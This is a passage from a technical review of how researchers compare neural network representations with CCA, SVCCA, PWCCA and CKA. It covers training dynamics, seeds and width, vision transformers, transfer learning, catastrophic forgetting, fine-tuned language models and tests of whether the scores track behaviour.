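| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

Chance is about 8% here, and Kornblith and colleagues conclude that every score passed. CCA probably passed this time because all the sublayers have the same width and there were far more tokens than neurons, so neither the theorem nor accidental overlap interfered with its scores. Its failure on the convolutional networks is therefore not evidence that it fails everywhere.

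The scaling step directly tests whether the sizes of directions matter. CCA scored 87.8% before and after scaling, because multiplying each channel by its own constant can't change a canonical correlation. Linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, and after scaling it showed a checkerboard pattern, in which attention sublayers resembled each other more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers, and vice versa. The pattern was consistent across the ten networks, so the scales carry information that CCA discards. But at the other three points, CCA identified the corresponding sublayer more often than linear CKA did.

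## What did comparing seeds, widths and stages of training show?

The first studies to use SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA to compare networks across seeds, widths and stages of training appeared between 2017 and 2019, and mostly used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow the layers of a convolutional network and a residual network through training. (A residual network, or ResNet, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so information can bypass the block.) In general, the layers nearest the input reached their final representations first and higher layers followed, except at the very top of the network. The order was the same in a recurrent network.

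This order may be partly automatic, because any first layer, trained or not, computes its responses directly from the pixels and so probably has less room to move away from its starting point than a higher layer. But other measures gave a similar order. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) applied CKA to graphs of how each layer groups its inputs, and the shallower layers again settled much earlier. Morcos and colleagues found the same order when they used PWCCA on LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory for earlier words. In a deeper LSTM, the result changed noticeably when they used the plain average of the canonical correlations, so that part of the evidence depends on how the correlations are weighted.

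Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found an exception to the pattern of lower layers settling first. They trained a two-layer LSTM on more than 227 million words of Wikipedia, and the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. They suggest that their much larger training set gave the network enough data in the early epochs (passes through the data). However, a two-layer network allows only one comparison between layers.

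The order does hold in larger language models. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, studied Pythia, a family of Transformers with public checkpoints from throughout training. In five models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, they used linear CKA to compare each layer's activations during training with its final activations. Earlier layers approached their final state sooner at every size, and larger models settled sooner than smaller ones. A fifth of the way through training, the average score in the largest model was 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for the attention parts, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest.

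Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the layers of larger models stabilise within the first fifth of training. That is a generous reading, since a CKA of 0.7 or 0.8 still leaves room for change, especially in directions with little variance. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) instead compared the dictionaries of activations that describe each layer, and found that only the first two layers converged, and only in the last third of training. So later work gives stronger support for the order in which layers settle than for the idea that most of them settle early.

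Researchers disagree about why shallower layers stop changing first. According to *Which Layer is Learning Faster?*, these layers sit in flatter regions of the loss (the error that training reduces), so their gradients are steadier and they train faster. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists this explanation alongside others that partly contradict it. In particular, shallow layers may stop changing because they have reached a good state, or because the gradients reaching them have become too small to change them. A similarity score can't distinguish these cases, because the activations stop changing in both.

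*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured the effective number of dimensions in each layer as Transformers learned eight tasks. This number dropped sharply during training, and in all 32 combinations of task and model size it dropped most in the layers nearest the output. The finding is compatible with lower layers reaching their final representations first, because a layer can lose dimensions early and still be far from its final representation. Together, though, the results make it harder to say that learning as a whole runs from bottom to top.

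Saphra and Lopez also used SVCCA to study what a network learns at each stage of training. They trained separate networks to predict a label for the next word, such as its part of speech or its topic (the Wikipedia article it came from), and compared the language model at each epoch with these finished taggers. The language model's recurrent layers resembled the part-of-speech tagger most. Their similarity to the topic tagger was the lowest and the slowest to stabilise, which suggests that the model learns local properties of words before the subject of a text. As a control, they trained taggers on shuffled labels, and the language model's similarity to these was still above zero. The model even resembled the topic tagger less than the version trained on shuffled labels, so a low positive score here is not evidence that the model represents topic.

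### Freezing layers to save computation

If the lower layers stop changing early, there is little reason to keep updating them. Raghu and colleagues proposed freeze training, which fixes the weights of one layer after another, starting from the input. In their linear schedule, layer k of L freezes after a fraction k/L of training, so the third layer of a ten-layer network would stop learning after 30% of the steps. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks instead of single layers. Frozen layers need no gradient computation. Averaged over ten runs, freeze training also seemed to improve accuracy on new images. Raghu and colleagues compare it to early stopping with a separate stopping point for each layer.

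Later results are more mixed. *FreezeOut* (2017), which also froze layers progressively, saved up to 20% of training time on CIFAR images. ResNets lost no accuracy, another design, DenseNet, lost 3%, and VGG networks did not benefit.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Egeria*, showed one reason why freezing layers on a fixed schedule is risky. They used PWCCA to track a 56-layer ResNet. The first group of layers was stable from about the 50th to the 90th epoch, but began changing again at the 100th, when the learning rate (the size of each update) was reduced. The same thing happened at the 150th. Freezing layers at the 20th or 50th epoch reduced accuracy by nearly 2%. A stable score therefore shows only that a layer has stopped changing at the current learning rate, and the layer may still have more to learn.

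PWCCA and SVCCA can also show that a layer has reached its final state only by comparing it with the final network, which isn't available during training. Egeria instead compares the network with a compressed copy of a recent version of itself to decide when to freeze layers, and unfreezes them when the learning rate falls. Its designers report training 19% to 43% faster without loss of accuracy. Freezing doesn't remove the forward pass, which took up to 35% of the time of each step, so Egeria stores the outputs of frozen layers and reuses them. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) reports that this kind of caching can severely reduce accuracy.

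Freezing seems to work better in fine-tuning, when an already trained network is adapted to a new task. *AutoFreeze* (2021) found that the lowest layers of a model reached high SVCCA similarity to their final state within one epoch of fine-tuning, while other layers took much longer. *SmartFRZ* (2024) reports that linear schedules work poorly in training from scratch, where the network is less robust than a pretrained one. Its own method learns when to freeze each layer and usually freezes the front layers first.

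Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, 2026) found the reverse of this rule when they continued training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on Chinese text. The model averaged 29.4% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when they froze the deep half, 26.6% when they trained everything, and 25.4% when they froze the shallow half. C-Eval questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and all three results are too close to that to be strong evidence. Still, which layers settle first during training from scratch is a separate question from which layers need to change when the data changes.

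### Do networks from different seeds agree?

Early comparisons suggested that networks trained from different seeds mostly don't learn the same representations. Raghu and colleagues compared two seeds with SVCCA and found that the first and last layers were alike while the middle ones differed. The neuron-matching method of Wang, Hu and colleagues gave scores near zero in most convolutional layers. For language models, Saphra and Lopez found that the SVCCA similarity between two seeds rose during training but peaked near 0.64. Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to match corresponding layers across seeds and were right 99.3% of the time, which looks like strong agreement.

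But the 99.3% is only how often the right layer scored highest, so it doesn't show how similar the layers are. The scores also measure different things. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons each have 10 strong directions with variance 100 and 90 weak directions with variance 1. They share the strong directions exactly, but their weak directions are unrelated.

| Score | Value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Average canonical correlation | 0.10 | 10 of 100 directions match |
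| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.11 | 90 directions remain, and 10 of them match |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | the 10 matching directions dominate the weighting |

The neuron-matching score could take either extreme value, depending on the tolerance. If the strong directions make up about 92% of every neuron's activity, every neuron has a match at a tolerance of 0.3 and none has one at 0.25.

Trained networks resemble this example. Kornblith and colleagues took the principal components of a layer in one network and multiplied each by the similarity matrix of the same layer in another. If the two networks represented a component alike, multiplying it by either network's matrix would give the same vector. This was roughly true for the largest components but not for the rest, and the shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layer. Just before the output, it had about 10, the number of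 classes in CIFAR-10.

So networks trained from different seeds share a few high-variance directions and differ in many low-variance ones. CCA measures how many directions they share, while CKA measures whether they share the ones that vary most. In the projection test by Raghu and colleagues, keeping 25 of 512 directions preserved the accuracy. This suggests that accuracy depends mostly on the high-variance directions, so the similarity between seeds is important even though the networks are not the same.

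Neuroscientists reached a similar view using RSA. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Johannes Mehrer, Courtney Spoerer, Kriegeskorte and Tim Kietzmann treated networks trained from different seeds like individual brains and compared their RDMs layer by layer. The networks classified images about equally well, but their representations differed substantially in the intermediate and higher layers. The centres of the categories were arranged in much the same way across networks, and most of the difference came from where individual images lay relative to them. This fits the shared subspace of about 10 dimensions, because training on ten classes fixes the centres but not the positions of the images around them. Mehrer and colleagues concluded that researchers who use networks as models of the brain should test several, since a result from one network may be specific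 to its seed.

### Learning and memorising

A network can learn to classify its training images perfectly even if their labels are random, but only by memorising them. Morcos and colleagues used this to test whether networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on new images, also learn more similar solutions than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same set of random labels. Both groups reached almost no training error. The researchers then used PWCCA to compare the networks in pairs, layer by layer.

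In the early layers, all the pairs were about equally similar, which the paper attributes to simple features, such as edges, that any labelling requires. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more alike than the memorising ones. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the generalising networks, even though they had learned the same wrong answers. This suggests that each one memorised the images in its own way. Their outputs agreed on the training images, whose labels they had all learned almost perfectly, but not on test images.

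Even the generalising networks were some distance apart in the later layers. Plain CCA and SVCCA gave broadly the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on the weighting, but Euclidean and cosine distances between activations showed no difference between the groups. The result needs wider testing, because Morcos and colleagues used only one architecture, one dataset and five networks per group.

### Wider networks are more alike

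Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of a convolutional network, multiplying the number of channels in every layer by factors from 0.25 to 7. They trained five networks at each width. Wider networks were much more similar to one another than narrower ones were. Because width itself can affect the similarity score, they compared 128 randomly chosen channels from the final layer at every width. They argue that this would, if anything, understate how similar the wide networks are.

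Training caused most of the effect of width. As width increased, the PWCCA distance (one minus the similarity) fell from about 0.67 to 0.63 in untrained networks and from about 0.47 to 0.28 in trained ones.

Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the result with CKA, on networks with up to 4,096 channels per layer. Similarity between seeds approached 1 as the layers widened, and early layers reached high similarity with fewer channels than later ones. Networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network, so narrow networks don't just learn noisier versions of a wide network's representations. Because two different measures agree that similarity between seeds increases with width, this is one of the better-supported findings of the period.

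Across these networks, test accuracy and the distance between pairs had a correlation of −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity might predict accuracy without any test data. But wider networks are both more accurate and more alike, so width alone could explain the correlation. Showing that similarity itself predicts accuracy would require comparing networks of the same width.

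Networks with similar accuracy can also have different representations. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different seeds and learning rates, and computed the CCA distance between the eighth layers of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters, one of them very unlike the other four, and the clusters corresponded to the learning rates. All the networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy. The same clusters had appeared in an earlier study that measured how well each network kept working as its channels were deleted one by one, which connects the clusters to a difference in what the networks do.

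### When extra layers add nothing

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study what happens when a network is too deep. They repeated each layer of a convolutional network two, four or eight times and trained the resulting networks on CIFAR-10. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 94.1% to 95.0%, but four times the depth gave 93.2% and eight times gave 91.9%.

In the deepest network, more than half the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. A high CKA score can hide small but useful changes, so a simple linear classifier was also trained on each layer's activations. In the shallower networks, the classifier's accuracy improved steadily with depth. In the deepest one, it stopped improving less than halfway through, so the remaining layers did not make the classes easier to separate. Because this check doesn't rely on CKA, it makes the diagnosis much more convincing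 than the score alone.

A 62-layer ResNet did not have this problem. CKA showed a grid instead, because activations recorded after a block's input was added back resembled one another, while those from inside the blocks did not. Later researchers found long runs of nearly identical layers in large ResNets too, and called them block structure.

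## What did comparing architectures, tasks and fine-tuned models show?

Researchers can easily guess which layers should match when two networks share an architecture, but they have to rely on the similarity score when the architectures differ. Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA to compare plain convolutional networks with residual ones on CIFAR-10, at depths from 10 to 32 layers. As the networks got deeper, the new layers appeared to fit between the old ones. The other scores they tried showed no meaningful relationship between architectures.

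All of these networks were convolutional, so they had a lot in common before training began. Later studies compared networks that differ more, and also compared networks before and after they learned a new task.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring parts of an image, so distant parts influence each other only after many layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. Its self-attention layers let every token draw on every other from the first layer. By 2021, ViTs classified images as well as convolutional networks did. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) investigated whether they did so in the same way by comparing four ViTs with two ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a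 very large collection of labelled images.

Within each ResNet, CKA was low between the lower and higher layers, and the scores grouped the layers into stages. Within each ViT, CKA was high between almost all layers, even between those near the input and those near the output. Across the two types, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT had no close counterpart in the ResNet. The team thought this was probably because these layers mainly update the class token, an extra token used to make the network's prediction.

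This correspondence depends on the training data. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) repeated the comparison on small datasets and found a case where the ViT needed more layers than before to reach the same representation as the ResNet.

The map can be uniform even if a ViT's layers do a lot, because ViTs, like ResNets, carry each block's input forward through skip connections, and this carried-over part can dominate CKA. Suppose a block adds activity unrelated to its input, in previously silent neurons, and spreads it over as many equally strong directions as the input has. If the new activity is half as large as the input, CKA between the block's input and output is still 4/√17, or 0.97.

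Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared the size of the skip connection's signal with the size of the block's output and found that skip connections carry much more in ViTs than in ResNets. They also found a change halfway through the ViT that the CKA map does not show. In the first half, the blocks change the patch tokens a lot and the class token little, and in the second half they do the reverse.

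Training new ViTs without the skip connections in one block split the uniform map in two, with little similarity between the layers before that block and those after it. Performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. The skip connections therefore produce the uniformity, but a ViT can classify images fairly well without it.

Another experiment examined why the lower layers of the two architectures differ. Each self-attention layer has several heads, and each head draws information from different parts of the image. In the lowest ViT layers, some heads draw on nearby parts and others on the whole image. The team grouped the first block's heads by how far away they draw information and compared each group with the ResNet's lower layers. CKA fell steadily as the distance grew. This links the difference between the architectures to the use of distant information, although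 it doesn't show how much the network depends on the distant heads.

The team also found that in the final block of a ViT, the token for each interior patch still resembled that patch of the input image more than any other, while the ResNet's responses were much less tied to a location. This difference came partly from the training setup, because the ResNets averaged over all locations before classifying and the ViTs did not. When the researchers trained a ViT to average its tokens too, the tokens became less tied to their locations, so self-attention could not account for the whole difference.

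Lower layers trained on a tenth of JFT-300M already resembled those trained on all of it, while higher layers needed much more data, especially in the larger model. CKA was also less informative here, because a low score shows that a representation differs from that of the model trained on all the data, but not whether it is worse. The team therefore trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations. In the larger ViTs, classifiers trained on the middle layers were up to 30 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet when the model had been trained on JFT-300M rather than on ImageNet alone.

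### Different geometry, similar dynamics

Researchers can test more directly whether two recurrent networks compute in the same way, because they can study how the networks' activity changes over time. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. They used 30 random seeds for each combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three widths and four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights).

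In the first task, each network receives three streams of occasional pulses, each +1 or −1, and must keep reporting the last pulse in each stream. All the networks learned to do this with low error. The team then fed them the same inputs and compared their activity with SVCCA. The scores grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings.

The team also looked for each network's fixed points, which are states that stay the same, or nearly the same, when the input is constant. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and activity moved from these towards one of the corners. The team turned each network into a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. These graphs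 were very similar across architectures.

The networks thus shared a memory mechanism but differed in the geometry of the states that store the memory. The task and the method of comparison explain part of this similarity. The task has eight possible answers, so any network that solves it by settling into stable states needs about eight of them. The graph also ignores the shape of the path between states. The method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the team left out the others, which were less than 10% of the total.

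The other two tasks gave more mixed results. In the first, the network had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency. Each frequency had a single fixed point with an oscillation around it, and the oscillation's speed differed slightly but systematically between architectures. In the second, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. The networks used a similar strategy, keeping the running total along a line of fixed points, but the arrangement of these points varied with the activation function. Networks with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, spread the total over more dimensions than simple recurrent networks did.

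SVCCA was particularly misleading on this third task. Its score could be higher between an untrained network and a trained one than between two trained networks with different activation functions, so it depended more on the activation function than on whether the network could do the task. This matters for neuroscience because researchers have used canonical correlation to compare recurrent networks with brain recordings, and a good match might reflect an arbitrary modelling choice.

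### What a network keeps when the task changes

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, using the same architecture for all of them. Networks trained on different datasets had similar representations in their early layers but not in their later ones. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so the early similarity comes from training and not just from the architecture.

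This suggests that a network could reuse its early layers on a new task. In transfer learning, developers train a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet and compared it with networks trained from random weights. The table gives their CKA scores for chest X-rays:

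| Networks compared | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original ImageNet network | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and trained from random weights | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two trained from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

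Networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights stayed similar, with the higher layers changing most. The researchers describe the gap between the second row and the last two as an order of magnitude even near the output, but in stage 4 it is only two- to fourfold. The scores close to zero are also surprising, because Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10 were very similar. The order of the rows is therefore more reliable than the values.

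Even a high score doesn't show that the old features are what helps on the new task. To test whether they do, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the new task's images (photographs, clip art and quick drawings) into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. For photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of starting from ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the network was reusing visual features. Drawings showed no such trend. When the researchers shuffled individual pixels, the pretrained networks still learned quickly, while networks starting from random weights slowed down drastically. Part of the benefit therefore comes from what the team calls low-level statistics of the data, rather than from recognising shapes.

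They also averaged the fine-tuned networks' weights in varying proportions to test whether the networks had found the same solution. Every mixture of two fine-tuned networks worked about as well as the originals. Mixtures of two networks trained from random weights performed much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights. CKA compares only activations, so it could not have shown that the weights were compatible.

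How much fine-tuning changes a network also depends on the new data. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared ViTs before and after fine-tuning and found little change on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which resemble the original photographs, and more on retinal scans and satellite images. The first four or five layers changed little on every dataset. But a layer can stay the same without being useful, so *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) combines similarity scores with two other tests. One transfers only the first few blocks and reinitializes the rest. The other resets layers to their earlier weights after fine-tuning and measures how much worse the network performs.

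### Freezing layers in few-shot learning

Few-shot learning is an extreme form of transfer, because the network sees only a few labelled examples of each new class. In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a popular few-shot method, an inner loop adapts the network to one small task with a few gradient steps, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that this adaptation works well across many tasks. MAML might work because the starting weights let the network change quickly, or because they already contain features that suit most tasks.

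Aniruddh Raghu, Maithra Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, compared each layer before and after adaptation. Canonical correlation similarity was above 0.9 in the four convolutional layers but below 0.5 in the final layer, which assigns the classes. CKA showed the same pattern. The final layer has to change because its first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

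These scores are what one would expect if MAML reuses its features, but a few gradient steps on a few images could hardly change a layer much, and a small change might still matter. The researchers therefore froze layers during adaptation and measured accuracy on tasks with five classes, where guessing gives 20%:

| Layers frozen during adaptation | One example per class | Five examples per class |
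|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| All four convolutional layers | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing all four layers lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with one example per class and by 2.1 with five. The second drop is larger than the reported error margins, so adapting these layers helps a little when there are more examples, but most of the accuracy comes from features the network had before adapting.

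The team then removed the inner loop for everything except the final layer, during both training and testing. The simplified method performed about as well as MAML on most image and control tasks, and each training step was 1.7 times as fast on average. This is one of the clearest cases of a similarity score leading to a useful change in a method. The team used the score to identify layers that might not need adapting, and the freezing experiment and the new method confirmed that they didn't.

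### Which layers forget

A network that learns a second task often gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and trained three types of convolutional network on them in sequence. They used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second task, and found that the lower layers hardly changed while the higher layers changed a lot. The same happened on CIFAR-100 when the categories stayed the same but the objects in them changed, for example from apples to oranges.

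A layer can change without causing forgetting, so the team ran two further tests. In the first, the network learned the second task almost as well with its lowest layers frozen, which shows that those layers did not need to change. In the second, the team trained the network normally on both tasks, then reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the accuracy on the first task, and resetting the lowest ones did far less. This is direct evidence that changes in the higher layers cause the forgetting.

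Two common remedies for forgetting limit these changes in the higher layers. One penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task, and the other mixes some of the old data into the new training. As Ramasesh and colleagues strengthened either remedy, CKA between the higher layers before and after the second task rose. But they also describe a method, weight orthogonalization, that prevents forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers. A low CKA score after further training therefore doesn't prove that a network has forgotten anything.

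The results on task similarity were puzzling at first, because similar tasks caused less forgetting in one experiment and more in another. A network trained to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less if the second task also involved objects than if it involved animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, a second task on objects made the network forget the object classes more than the animal classes.

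To explain this, the team analysed a simplified network in which only the final layer keeps learning. Let g(x) be the list of fixed features the network computes for an input x. In one step of training on the second task, the output for an old input x changes by an amount that depends on the overlaps

Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

with the new training inputs x′. These overlaps resemble the entries of the similarity matrix in CKA, but here one input comes from each task. If all the overlaps are zero, the output for x doesn't change and the network forgets nothing. If the two tasks are identical, the overlaps are large but the training pushes the outputs in the right direction. Forgetting is therefore worst in between, where the network represents the tasks as similar but they require different answers.

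This explains the results of both experiments. A network trained only on objects does not learn to represent animals very differently, so animals fall in the middle range of similarity, where forgetting is worst. A network that has learned to separate animals from objects represents them differently enough to protect the animal classes from forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues confirmed the prediction by blending images and labels from the two tasks in different proportions, and forgetting was worst for intermediate blends. They also reduced forgetting by adding an "other" category of assorted images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently.

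### Fine-tuned language models

Forgetting also affects language models when developers fine-tune them after initial training on large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers that it did not write. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) applied both methods to Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its performance on unrelated benchmarks.

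Benchmark scores can fall for superficial reasons, such as a change in the format of the answers. To see whether the models had changed more deeply, the researchers compared the original and fine-tuned models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. They used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning therefore changed the model's representations of unrelated text much more than reinforcement learning did. The comparison doesn't show why, or whether that change caused the forgetting.

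The paper bases its explanation on a different measurement, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far apart the original and fine-tuned models' probability distributions over answers are on the new task. The researchers took a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it to answer an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods and settings in this network, and 71% in the language models.

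Changes in the hidden activations predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for 52% to 55% in the small network. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured these changes as distances between individual activations, which are affected by rotations that leave CKA unchanged. The result is therefore evidence against measuring change that way, and doesn't show how well CKA would have predicted forgetting.

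They tested the explanation by changing the training data. For the digit task, they used supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels that would keep the network's outputs as close as possible to the original ones. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

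These experiments support the view that forgetting depends on how much training shifts the model's answers, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it starts from answers the model already tends to give. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain how a large shift on one task damages performance on others. They mention interference between representations as a possible cause, but a similarity score on Wikipedia paragraphs can't show whether it is. Resetting or freezing parts of the fine-tuned language models, as Ramasesh and colleagues did with image classifiers, would be a more direct test.

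## Do the scores track what a network does?

In the studies of transfer and forgetting, researchers had to freeze or reset layers to find out whether a change in activations affected a network's answers. A more general test is to collect networks whose behaviour differs by a known amount and check whether the similarity scores differ accordingly. Tests like this have found that some scores fall when behaviour stays the same, and some hardly change when behaviour gets much worse.

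### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two terms from statistics. A score should be sensitive and specific, meaning that it responds to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes. They compared PWCCA and linear CKA with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain.

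One test of specificity used five pairs of 12-layer BERT language models, with the two models in each pair differing only in random seed. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

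To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to judge the sentiment of sentences. With all the components, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detected when the measured change in the layer was larger than the change from using a different random seed.

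| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier's accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it weights directions by the variance they explain. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and 50 directions with variance 1. Deleting the 50 weak directions removes a third of the variance, but CKA between the full layer and what remains is still 0.998. The squared Procrustes distance between them, which runs from 0 to 2 for layers scaled to the same size, is 0.37.

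CKA is meant to give little weight to low-variance directions. This is easier to defend when a network is tested on the task it was trained on. In the projection test by Raghu and colleagues, such a network kept its accuracy with 25 of 512 directions. But BERT had not been trained to judge sentiment, so the information a classifier needs may well lie in those low-variance directions.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to measure how much an instruction at the start of a conversation changes a language model's activations. It explains CKA's insensitivity to small changes by showing that the fall in the score is at most proportional to the square of the change's size. A change a tenth as large can therefore lower CKA by only about a hundredth as much. The paper takes this as support for using CKA as a proxy for the size of a change, but the bound doesn't rule out a large change when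 CKA falls only slightly. It implies only that a large fall means the activations changed a lot.

### Was matching layers across seeds a fair standard?

Ding and colleagues then replaced their intuitions with measurements. For each set of representations, they took the one with the best accuracy on some task as a reference. They calculated how far every other representation was from it, both in accuracy and according to each similarity measure, and correlated the two rankings. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations:

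| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | sentiment classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed of BERT and components deleted | sentiment classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed of BERT | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
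| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of a ResNet | corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computable |

The third row undermines the specificity test. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned from different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where the sentences share words but one doesn't follow from the other. So some differences between seeds are real differences in behaviour. PWCCA, whose strong response to seeds counted against it in the first test, had the highest correlation here.

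The layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues used to argue for CKA also relies on an intuition about seeds, that the same layer should match across networks trained from different seeds. *ReSi* calls this grounding by design, because the researchers decide in advance which representations ought to match. The test is fair for finding which layers correspond. But a measure may be able to pass it by detecting only the few directions that seeds share, and so miss whatever makes one seed's network fail on sentences that another gets right.

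The last three rows are discouraging for every measure. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these sets than in the third row, which would make the differences harder to detect. Their tests also covered only a few behaviours. Still, the later *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) gives a similar impression of CKA. It covers trained networks in which one layer was reset to its starting weights or given new random ones. Linear CKA could distinguish the two cases, but it predicted the damaged networks' accuracy less well than two other measures did, one of which was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions.

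### Moving some of the points

Conversely, a score can fall even though the network's behaviour doesn't change. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied how linear CKA changes when the activations for some inputs all shift by the same amount in the same direction, while the others stay fixed.

The square X shows the effect. Inputs 1 and 2 have a first coordinate of 1, and inputs 3 and 4 have −1, so a classifier can separate the two pairs by looking at the first neuron alone. Now move inputs 3 and 4 by 4 units along the second neuron's axis:

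(1,1), (1,−1), (−1,5), (−1,3).

The first coordinates haven't changed, so the same classifier still works, with the same margin. After centering, the new layer's two neurons have responses (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −3, 3, 1). Their dot products with the two neurons of X are 4, −8, 0 and 4, whose squares add up to 96. The denominator is the product of √32 = 5.66 for X and √544 = 23.32 for the new layer, so CKA is 96/131.9 = 0.73.

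Moving the points further lowers the score towards a limit, which Davari and colleagues give in general form:

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/r² · √D.

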